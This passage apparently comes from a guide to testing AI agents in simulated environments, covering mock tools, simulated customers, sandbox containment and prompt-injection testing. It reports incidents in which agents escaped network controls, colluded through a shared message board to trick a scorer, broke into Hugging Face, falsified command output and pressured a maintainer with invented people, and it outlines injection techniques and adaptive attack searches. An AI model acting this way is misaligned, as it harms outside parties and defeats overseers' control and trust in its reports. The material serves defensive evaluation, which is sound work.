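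For the bank, a program should therefore handle anything the agent can change. A language model is a reasonable stand-in for tools that only return text, such as a search of public web pages.

### Learning a tool's behaviour from real calls

A stateful mock is consistent with itself but can still be wrong about how the real service behaves. To address this, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, opened test accounts on real applications such as Slack and Lark, a workplace suite with chat and calendars. People wrote valid calls for each tool, and a language model altered them to provoke errors, for example by leaving out a required field or combining contradictory values. The researchers recorded how the real service responded to all of these calls, and a language model used the recordings to write a Python program that imitates the tool and keeps its own data.

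They compared these programs with 50 real interactions with Lark, half of which had succeeded. Before each comparison, they rebuilt the data that the real service had held at that moment, so that a missing calendar would not be mistaken for a fault in the program. The programs matched the real service on whether the call should succeed in 94% of cases, compared with 58% for a simulator built from the documentation alone. That simulator rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls and accepted 8 of the 25 invalid ones, so it would have failed agents that acted correctly and passed some that did not.

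The test was small, with only fifty interactions with one application, and it does not show how errors add up over a long conversation. Still, the difference is too large to be chance, and the method is easy to copy. The bank could collect a few hundred real responses from its refund system, including plenty of refusals, and check that its mock gives the same answers.

Some agents look at a screen, click and type as a person would instead of calling tools through code, so they need a whole application to work in. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, describe six such applications that they built at Microsoft, including an email service, a calendar and a marketplace. They recorded people using an existing application and gave the recordings to a coding agent, which wrote the web pages, the server program, the database and a script that fills the database with an invented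 user's data. The email application contains the inbox of an employee at a small IT firm, with projects and meetings that are consistent with each other. The first version usually had buttons that did nothing and missing cases, which the coding agent repaired over three to five rounds of human review.

Because the team controls every part of these applications, an agent can send an email or complete a purchase without affecting anyone. To score a run, a program lists every database row that changed, and a grading model judges whether the task called for those changes and no others. Awadallah and colleagues built the applications mainly to produce training data, but testers could use them the same way. However, reviewers accept a copy once it behaves as the original did in the recorded sessions, so a feature that nobody used in those sessions may be missing or wrong.

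### A language model as the customer

Refund requests usually take several messages, so the sandbox also has to simulate the customer. In *τ-bench*, which set the pattern for many later tests, one language model plays the customer from written instructions. In the bank's version, the model might be told that it is Maria Lopez, who wants one of two $35 fees back, will accept a credit towards future fees only if a refund is impossible, and is in a hurry. The agent has its tools and the bank's policy but never sees these instructions, and the customer model cannot see the agent's tool calls. The two exchange messages until the customer model writes a stop signal. A program then checks the final database and whether the agent's messages contain any figures the customer asked for.

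This check requires instructions that allow only one correct result. If Maria's instructions did not mention the credit, the model playing her might accept it in one run and refuse it in the next, and an agent that behaved equally well both times would fail once. *τ-bench* ran each shop task more than 40 times to find such gaps, and examined the tasks where the agent rarely or never succeeded.

The simulated customer also makes mistakes, such as forgetting a condition or agreeing to something the instructions rule out. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark of the same kind, compared candidate models for the role by how often their mistakes affected the result. Mistakes did so in 23.9% of runs in one set of tests with GLM-5.2 as the customer, and in 50% of runs in another set with Qwen3.5. A team that scores only the final database would count many of these runs against the agent.

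### What changed when people played the customers

A simulated customer can follow its instructions perfectly and still be unlike a real one. To measure the difference, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in the 165 shop and airline tasks of *τ-bench*. Three separate groups each covered every task, which gave 495 conversations. The agent was always GPT-5.2. They then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer.

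Their User-Sim Index averages six scores from 0 to 100. Four of them compare behaviour: writing style, how much information the customer gives at once, how the customer asks for or expresses doubt, and how the customer reacts to trouble. Each combines several simple measures. If a measure is M for the simulator and H for people, its similarity is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, GPT-4o used a polite phrase in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a similarity of 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a similarity of 7. The fifth score compares the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people, in groups of tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares the ratings that simulators and people gave the agent in a survey afterwards.

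Zhou and colleagues compared the groups of people with one another and got an index of 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not always better at simulating customers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7. The index is approximate because it relies on matching words and patterns. For instance, it counts angry words without checking whether the agent did anything to cause them.

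A simulated customer can make the agent's task easier than a person does. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer typed only a name and postcode when the agent asked for them, was unsure which order it was, and needed eight messages. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences that anticipated the agent's questions, and needed three. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. The success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

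Simulated customers were also poor judges of the service. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did, by 55% of the length of the scale. The database check often disagreed with people too. They considered 70.6% of the runs that failed the check successful, and a third of the runs that passed it unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check may still have been right in these cases, because a customer may believe an agent that reports a refund it never made, though some tasks have known faults in their answer keys. Either way, a high score in such a test is weak evidence that customers will be satisfied.

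Telling the model to act more like a person did not solve the problem. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and push back after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

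### Different customers, different errors

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, asked whether a simulator represents some customers better than others. They first ran the 115 shop tasks of *τ-bench* with GPT-4o as the agent and each of four models as the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The size of this gap is uncertain because they ran each simulator only three times and the results varied by about 3 points between runs. Even so, a bank that changed its simulator between two tests could easily mistake such a gap for an improvement in its agent.

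Seshadri and colleagues then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. The American participants were white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, in three age groups. Each person did four of 18 shop tasks. The researchers sorted the tasks into six difficulty levels and calculated the absolute difference between the agent's success rates with people and with simulated customers at each level. The calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of human conversations at each level. It would be zero if the two success rates matched at every level.

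| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference between the two American groups remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people over 55, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although the second figure came from only 22 people. The differences in success rates between countries could be due to chance. Because race and dialect were correlated in the American sample, the study cannot separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. Whatever the cause, a bank that tests only with a standard simulator would overestimate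 how well its agent serves some customers, without knowing which ones.

Prompts that describe a particular kind of customer had mixed effects. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and home city reduced the calibration error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but a Kenyan name and home city raised the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

### Does simulation flatter the agent?

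The two studies seem to disagree about how simulated users distort an agent's results. Zhou and colleagues found that most simulators made the agent look better than it was with people. Seshadri and colleagues report that simulation made it look worse on the hardest tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

Much of the disagreement comes from how Seshadri and colleagues defined difficulty. They ran each task five times with a simulated customer and chose three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. The agent never succeeded on the hardest tasks with a simulated customer, so it could only do as well or better with people. With the American participants it succeeded 30.8% of the time. Some of these tasks probably ranked as hardest because of bad luck, since an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time. The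 agent always succeeded on the easiest tasks with a simulated customer, so it could only do as well or worse with people. Zhou and colleagues avoided most of this effect by grouping tasks by their average result over all the simulators.

Across all 18 tasks, the agent succeeded 50% of the time with simulated customers and 45.2% with the American participants. Simulation therefore overstated the agent's success rate in this study too, by about 5 percentage points.

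The studies also treated human error differently. Zhou and colleagues had a language model screen the conversations and kept only those where the participant had played the role well, which probably removed some failures that people caused. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, and blamed the customer alone for 62% of the first group and 40% of the second. This may help explain why the agent did so much worse with people in their study, though they also used an older agent and a different mix of tasks. It is hard to say which figure is closer to live service. Real customers do misunderstand and leave things out, but they know what they want, while a participant can misread the instructions.

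A simulator can lower the agent's score without being more realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, cites research in which models trained on real users' messages exposed weaknesses that more cooperative simulators had missed. One such model, UserLM-8B, was included in the 451-person study. The agent succeeded less often with UserLM-8B than with people, but the simulator's index was only 62.0. It gave nearly twice as many account numbers and similar details per message as people did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the agent's low success rate to the simulator's trouble following complicated instructions.

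### Choosing a simulated customer

A team choosing a simulator should first check whether the agent succeeds and fails with it as it does with people, because natural-sounding messages are a poor substitute for this check. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) reused 483 human conversations with GPT-5.2 to compare several ways of giving a simulator a personality. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the customer, the PPol method scored highest on one measure of natural behaviour, but the agent's success rate was 34 points away from its rate with people. The plain simulator, which used the same model without a personality, was 21 points away. Kantharuban and Mueller's method, which learns from recorded conversations, reduced the difference to 12 points. With GPT-5.4 Mini, however, it did no better than the plain simulator, which was 9 points away. PPol's developers tuned it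 on the same features that the measure of natural behaviour uses, so the contrast is somewhat exaggerated. But the plain simulator also beat other personality methods in several comparisons, which makes it a sensible starting point.

The team should also test its quality checks by breaking the simulator on purpose. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the researchers planted ten faults in simulated users who were working with agents on websites, documents and similar projects. Some of these users approved broken work, pursued the wrong goal or favoured one agent over the others. Three existing sets of measures each detected five or six of the faults, and the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none. None of the four detected the favouritism. The researchers' own new measures detected all ten faults, but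 the researchers had also designed the faults. The bank could try this by instructing its simulated customers to accept a refund of the wrong amount. If the bank's checks still rate these customers as realistic, the checks will not catch a simulator that does this by accident.

These problems matter less when the bank compares two versions of its agent, provided that the simulator inflates both scores equally, which it will not always do. For example, if one version asks careful questions and the other acts on whatever information it has, a simulated customer who explains everything at the start removes the advantage of asking. The version that doesn't ask may then score higher in the sandbox and do worse with real customers.

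Zhou, Sun and colleagues therefore recommend using simulators for the broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every area to check whether the ranking of the agents and the main conclusions still hold. If the team adjusts its simulator to match human conversations, it should set other conversations aside to check the result. With 100 human conversations and a success rate near 60%, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, which is as large as the gap between simulators that Seshadri and colleagues found. Halving that margin takes about 400 conversations. The bank should also recruit enough older people and speakers of different dialects to report their results separately, because an average could hide the customers whom the agent serves worst.

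## Keeping the system's actions inside the sandbox

A mock refund tool protects real accounts only if the agent has no other way to reach them. The model usually runs on its developer's servers, while the sandbox contains the programs that carry out its requests. An agent with only the bank's email, account and refund tools can do little beyond using them, but one that writes and runs its own code can try anything the computer and network permit.

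In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic splits the risk of using an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while containment limits the possible damage, which grows as agents become more capable and get more access.

### The layers and what each one stops

The lightest barrier is the operating system's ordinary separation of programs, which gives each one its own memory and lets it open only certain files. A container goes further by giving a group of programs its own isolated view of the computer, with separate files and a fixed share of memory, so a faulty script cannot delete another test's files. But all the containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, and a flaw there can expose them all. Amazon trains coding agents in containers like these and created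 3.1 million of them in two weeks. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the service in *Sandman* but do not claim that it would withstand a malicious program on the same machine.

A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. An agent that exploits a flaw in that kernel is still inside the virtual machine and needs a second flaw, in the software that simulates the hardware, to get out. This is ample protection against an agent's mistakes, but it may not stop an agent that is good at hacking. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security company Trail of Bits, which tried this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough. Each extra feature, even a display, adds software that may have flaws, so testers should remove whatever the test does not need.

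Denying network access by default means that the sandbox can contact only the addresses that testers have listed. If the bank's agent follows an instruction in a hostile email to send account details to an unlisted website, the connection fails. Testers need to check that the block works after configuring it. When Yan and colleagues checked six sandboxes labelled as having no outgoing access, all six reached the internet, because the software had attached the label without installing the rules. They also found that an unrelated program could run commands inside sandboxes whose outgoing traffic was blocked, which could have changed test results. Blocking traffic in both directions raised the typical time to create a sandbox from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds, a small delay for most tests.

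The agent also needs credentials, such as passwords and access keys, to use its tools. These should work only on the mock services and expire soon after the run, so that a stolen credential gives no access to real systems. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database could not have done so if its credentials had worked only on a mock database.

Live monitoring tracks the agent's commands, its network traffic and sometimes the model's written reasoning during the run. A log read the next morning can help explain an incident, but by then it is too late to prevent it. Monitoring is useful only if a person or program can stop the run. Stopping it means ending every program the agent started, cutting its connections and cancelling its credentials. Testers should rehearse this, because cancelling a job does not always end it. In a stress test of Amazon's service, abandoned requests kept creating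 sandboxes until the number running exceeded the number of slots for agents to use them by at least 4,181.

### What one run leaves behind

Restoring the database between trials removes only part of what a run leaves behind. Suppose the bank's agent saves a note that fee 102 has been refunded. If the note survives into the next trial, the agent may refuse Maria Lopez a refund she is owed, and the testers will record a failure that the previous run caused.

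Yan and colleagues found that the usual commands for restoring a folder of code did not undo the changes that test runs had made to installed packages, system settings and background programs. Amazon's service now records these at the start and either restores them or deletes the sandbox. It uses a sandbox no more than eight times, and retires it sooner if a verdict from it contradicts an earlier one. The service still misses changes to anything it did not record. Building a new sandbox for every run is safer, but this does not remove what an agent left on the public internet or in a service that several sandboxes share.

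### The UK AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, ran seven models on simulated computer networks, where each agent had to solve a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. The agents worked inside virtual machines, but AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the most the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report* of August 4, agents in 10 of the 122 runs acted against real people or organisations.

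AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. These counts are a poor guide to how often models behave like this, because one agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort. Resetting AISI's own machines would not have removed the accounts and files that this agent left on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and later agents found and reused them.

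No agent broke out of its virtual machine, but AISI had deliberately removed one layer of protection, the network block. The activity began on July 25, and AISI noticed it on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing data. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. Monitoring the test itself could have caught the behaviour sooner, but nobody had set that up.

The tests were also partly at fault. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the intended limits, and AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone. But some agents acted this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

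### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that agents in its July cybersecurity tests got around sandbox controls meant to block internet access. The agents then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

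The agents were also meant to work separately, but they left messages for one another in an internal service that their sandboxes shared. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by the evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents used this message board between July 7 and 13, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

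OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a crash of the shared service in early July did not know how significant that behavior was. They had the service rebuilt, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. By July 8 the agents had a new message board. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion.

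OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight from the incident, and the outside investigators did not assess its safeguards.

Greenblatt also reports that agents had falsified the displayed result of a command in more than 7% of the transcripts. The investigators saw only obvious trials of the technique and found no successful changes to the original transcripts from that week. Even so, the falsified results are a good reason to keep a test's logs where the agent cannot write to them.

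As in AISI's test, tasks that seemed impossible made the problem worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Testers can reduce the problem by checking that each task has a permitted solution and by accepting "I can't do this" as a way to end a run.

### What changed afterwards

OpenAI says it is isolating its sandboxes more strictly and has built network controls meant to keep a single compromised service from opening a path to the internet. It now requires monitoring the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever that model is trained or tested with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

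AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By October 1, when it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had made the three changes it had promised and could resume most testing: it had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. In its earlier incident report, AISI had reasoned that testers should have to justify each grant of internet access and that containment should not depend on a model keeping to its limits. AISI has since tested for similar attacks in simulation.

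In November, the Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber security and signals intelligence agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* (2026). The guidance is for organisations that test AI for cybersecurity work, especially where an agent can run code or has reduced safeguards. It recommends that they work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. They should also limit permissions, use short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke, and test their emergency shutdown. After an incident, they should fix the weaknesses and apply the lessons to later tests.

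The Australian guidance also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. OpenAI found that using the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product could reduce agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But if one run in ten had gone wrong before, a hundredfold reduction would still leave about ten bad runs in 10,000.

### Safer tests and realistic ones

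Every connection that testers remove makes the test safer and, usually, less like production. AISI gave its agents internet access because real attackers have it, and a test without it could underestimate what a model can do. Removing a connection can also make the scores inaccurate. Yan and colleagues ran known correct solutions to 500 programming tasks under different conditions. Fifteen solutions received different verdicts depending on the conditions, including 11 when the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. An agent that wrote the same correct code would have failed those tasks because of the sandbox.

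The bank has the same choice on a smaller scale. Suppose its agent looks up unfamiliar shop names on the web to help customers recognise a payment. The agent will fail at this if the web is blocked, but could send data out if it is open. The bank could instead supply saved copies of a few hundred pages, or allow a short list of sites through a filter that permits searches but no uploads. Either option leaves out some of what the agent would meet in production, so the bank should record the gap as a residual risk. It could also log blocked connections to see what the agent tried to reach and decide which missing parts are worth simulating.

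Some differences from production make a test more dangerous. OpenAI and AISI removed safeguards that ordinary users' systems have, to find out the most that the models could do. The bank only wants to know how its agent will behave in production, so keeping the agent's normal safeguards makes the test safer and more realistic.

### Is a sandbox enough?

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, mostly tries to weigh other people's arguments. He describes ordinary security failures at OpenAI. Staff saw the agents' messages in May and did nothing, and when they rebuilt the crashed service in July, they left a flaw in its operating system that had been public for weeks. Green also points to incidents at Anthropic and Google, and to traces of agents that outside investigators kept finding on public websites. About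 a week before he wrote, OpenAI announced another pause in training after it caught an agent contacting a remote chatbot. He suspects that the known cases are "just the tip of the iceberg". On this record, the sandboxes that AI companies were running in 2026 were not enough to contain their agents.

These sandboxes lacked layers of protection that their operators could have used. AISI left the network open, and OpenAI did not apply monitors and production safeguards that it already had. Making agents less likely to try to leave also helps. In deliberately weakened sandboxes, recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that simple measures reduced this by up to 96%.

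That reply assumes that monitors will keep working and that the barriers have no serious unknown flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle ground between security specialists and AI safety researchers. They describe a common view among the safety researchers that it will become harder to get models to pursue the aims their developers intend (alignment) as agents learn to reason covertly. Monitors that read a model's reasoning would then miss some of its plans. Unknown flaws are already a problem, since OpenAI had tested its sandbox and agents still found several flaws in the service it shared. The case for relying on a well-built sandbox is therefore strong for the bank's refund agent, which needs few connections and cannot run code, but much weaker for tests that ask a skilled agent to hack with its safeguards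 switched off.

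## Generating hostile inputs

Once the agent is contained, the bank's testers can attack it without endangering real accounts. They can start with the complaint email that hides an instruction to send a $90 refund to a different account. To turn this email into a test, they must decide which of the agent's inputs an attacker could realistically write to, how hard the attacker will try, and how a program can check whether the attack worked.

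### Where hostile text gets in

In a direct attack, the user writes the hostile text. A customer might tell the agent that the bank has dropped its refund limit, hoping this will outweigh the bank's own instructions. In an indirect attack, someone else plants the text in material that the agent reads while serving an innocent user. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to defend against both, which is to train models to rank instructions by source. The developer's instructions rank above the user's, and text that arrives through a tool ranks last.

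An email can carry a direct or an indirect attack. If Maria Lopez writes the false instruction herself, the attack is direct, and the agent may be right to refuse her altogether. If she forwards a letter in which a fraudster has hidden the instruction, the attack is indirect and she is a victim, so the agent should ignore the instruction but still refund her fee.

The agent also reads other people's words outside its inbox. Maria may attach a receipt, and an attacker can put instructions in a document or even an image. The attacking model that Wallace and colleagues trained produced a realistic coffee-shop receipt containing a malicious web address. A web page that the agent opens to identify a shop can contain hostile text too. Unlike an accidental tool failure, this kind of attack can also arrive through a tool that is working correctly. For instance, the bank's transaction list shows the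 reference line of every payment, and anyone who sends Maria one cent can write that line.

An agent's memory can delay the harm from an attack until a later conversation. If a hostile email gets the agent to save a note that Maria's refunds belong in another account, nothing goes wrong until she next asks for a refund, perhaps weeks later and in an innocent message. Resetting everything after each conversation is usually good practice, but here it would erase the note before it could cause harm. The test needs two conversations, with a reset only after the second.

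Testers should confirm that the hostile text reached the model, wherever they placed it. Agents that browse the web may read a page as code, as simplified text or as a screenshot. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that converting a page from one form to another can remove or alter an injection. If the bank's mail software strips out invisible text, the agent will pass the test without having received the attack.

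### Classes of attack

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) sorts 34 injection techniques into six classes by what the attacker changes in the text to make the model accept the same harmful request. Some attacks present the request as a command, for example by declaring earlier instructions void. Structural spoofing disguises the source, for example by making part of an email look like a system message or a tool's reply. Obfuscation, such as encoding or a change of language, makes the text hard for a filter to recognise but still readable to the model. Social engineering gives a reason to comply, such as urgency or a manager's authority. Scenario framing places the request in a game or a simulation. Output coercion dictates the form of the answer so that a refusal does not fit.

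The usual benchmarks for agent defences cover only two to four of these classes. A bank that tests with 500 emails, all supposedly from a manager, is mostly testing a single trick.

### A test case, step by step

For the email with the hidden instruction, the bank's test case would look like this:

1. **Benign task.** Maria asks for a refund of the duplicate fee. A correct run adds $35 to her account and pays nobody else.
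2. **Attacker's goal.** The agent sends $90 to an account that belongs to an invented fraudster.
3. **Place to insert text.** The testers mark a spot in the email, such as the space below the signature, and put the hostile text there.
4. **Attacked run.** The agent handles the email in a fresh copy of the sandbox.
5. **Check.** A program searches the database for the $90 payment and, separately, for Maria's $35.
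6. **Clean run.** The agent handles the same email with the marked spot left empty.

AgentDojo (2024), a benchmark whose simulated settings include a bank, introduced the method of pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal and scoring the result with a program. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) combine this method with clean runs. They tested 19 models on 40 computing tasks, such as debugging and managing files, pairing each task with whichever of 56 attacks fitted it. This produced 26,220 attacked runs with no added defence.

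According to a grading model, the agents completed an average of 63.2% of tasks in clean runs and 51.3% under attack. More than a third of the tasks failed without any attack, so clean runs are needed to avoid blaming the attacks for every failure. The comparison also reveals damage that the attacker did not aim for. Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in only 8.4% of runs, but the model's completion rate fell from 75.0% to 52.6%. An attack on the bank could similarly fail to steal $90 and still cost Maria her $35.

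Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, at 3.2% of runs, but Nguyen and colleagues do not count this as robustness because a spending cap cut its runs short. An agent that stops early has less opportunity to do what the attacker wants.

The measured success rate also depends on the scoring method. Across all models, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs according to the grading model and 15.4% according to programs that checked the sandbox for evidence, such as a stolen file. The grading model counts an attack as successful whenever the injected text influences what the agent does, while the programs count it only if it leaves a trace in the sandbox.

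### Fixed lists and adaptive search

A fixed list of attacks takes few resources to run and gives every system the same test. But developers can train against it, and none of its texts were written for the system under test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-examined 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. One of these defences marks trusted text, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but a search that kept revising its text succeeded more than 95% of the time.

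In an adaptive search, an attacking model revises the text after each failed attempt. For each attempt, Chen and colleagues' system restores the sandbox, inserts the current text and runs the agent. It then checks whether the agent's answer or the state of the sandbox meets the attacker's goal and, if not, which parts of the goal are unmet. One model works out from the run why the attack failed, and another rewrites the text. The rewrite may change the wording, format or position of the text, but not the user's task or the rest of the page. To avoid getting stuck refining one bad strategy, the search keeps an archive of different strategies and periodically returns to the original text.

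In October 2026 they reported results on 1,024 web tasks, with up to 64 attempts per task against agents built on seven models. Most of the attacks in the benchmark come from live websites. The original texts succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks and the adapted ones on 30.66% to 95.41%, depending on the model. The table gives the percentage for each model, with the results for adapted texts rounded:

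| Agent's model | Original text | Adapted text, all goals | Adapted text, goal is a false answer | Adapted text, goal is to change data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05 | 31 | 41 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 65 | 81 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 79 | 86 | 59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93 | 93 | 97 | 84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00 | 94 | 98 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93 | 95 | 97 | 90 |
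| Kimi K2 | 0.59 | 95 | 97 | 91 |

With the fixed texts alone, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 would have looked almost equal, at about half a percent each. The last column matters most for an agent that issues refunds, and the two models differ there by more than 60 points.

The comparison slightly disadvantages the original texts, which got one attempt each. Wallace and colleagues separated the effect of revising from that of repeating by giving an attacking model the same number of attempts under two conditions. The model succeeded on more tasks when it could see each result before writing the next attack than when it wrote every attack independently, and the advantage was largest when it had many attempts.

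Adaptive search does not always find many successful attacks. Damianakis and Psounis raised the share of AgentDojo scenarios they could break from 10.4% to 68.2% against Qwen3.6-35B, but only from 4.1% to 6.2% (from four to six of 97 scenarios) against Claude Haiku 5.5. Three other recent attackers did no better against Haiku 5.5. Haiku 5.5 may be that robust, but all of these attackers ran on small or mid-sized open models, and a stronger model might find more.

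An attacker that aims only for success also tends to repeat what works. The most successful attacker in that comparison broke 84.1% of the scenarios on Qwen3.6-35B, and more than 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. A version of AutoPI that tries every technique in turn broke only 42.9%, but it succeeded with 31 of the 34 techniques, compared with 21 for the other attacker. If the bank fixed only what the most successful attacker found, its agent might learn little more than to distrust claims of authority.

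### Why published success rates differ so much

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the highest rate looks low next to the 95% in the table above.

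The results differ mainly because the competition counted attempts and Chen and colleagues counted tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but participants broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The attack success rate per attempt also depends on the attackers' skill, because every failed attempt by a beginner lowers it.

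In *SIR*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that operate a whole computer. Their attacking model turns each failure into a written lesson and uses it in later attacks, including those on other tasks. With up to ten attempts in each of 50 cases, it succeeded in 24% of cases against Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% against Gemini 3.5 Flash. Fixed text had succeeded in 4% and 0%, respectively.

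| Study | The rate is a share of | What the attacker sees | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Attacked runs, with fixed text | Nothing | The injected text influences what the agent does (grading model's rate) |
| Chen and colleagues, adapted text | Tasks, with up to 64 attempts each | The agent's run and the unmet parts of the goal | The agent's answer or the sandbox meets the attacker's goal |
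| Dziemian and colleagues | Attempts | The conversation so far, the exact target action and the agent's response | In most scenarios, the agent does the harmful action and hides it from the user |
| Xiong and colleagues | Cases, with up to 10 attempts each | The agent's screens, actions and any reasoning that the model returns | The agent completes both the attacker's goal and the user's task |

Suppose the bank's agent refunds Maria's fee, sends the fraudster $90 and tells her about both payments. The attack fails under most of the competition's rules, because the agent revealed it, but succeeds under the other three definitions. If the agent pays the fraudster but doesn't refund Maria's fee, Xiong and colleagues would count the attack as a failure, while Chen and colleagues would count it as a success.

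Giving the attacker more information can also raise the rate. Participants in the competition knew exactly which tool call to trigger, while a real fraudster would have to guess the name of the bank's refund tool. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks.

Even a single paper may score the attacks it compares in different ways. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from research on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to produce forbidden content. A published study reported a success rate of 89% for its new method and 31% for an older one, but it counted the best of 392 responses to each request for the new method and a single response for the older one. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) cites other work in which stricter criteria lowered the reported success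 rates of popular attacks.

Errors by a grading model distort the measured attack success rate most when real successes are rare. Suppose 1% of attacks on the bank succeed, and the grading model catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the failed attacks. The measured rate will be 0.9% plus 1.98%, or about 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate. Chouldechova and colleagues show that such errors can also make two equally vulnerable systems look different, if the grading model misjudges one more often than the other.

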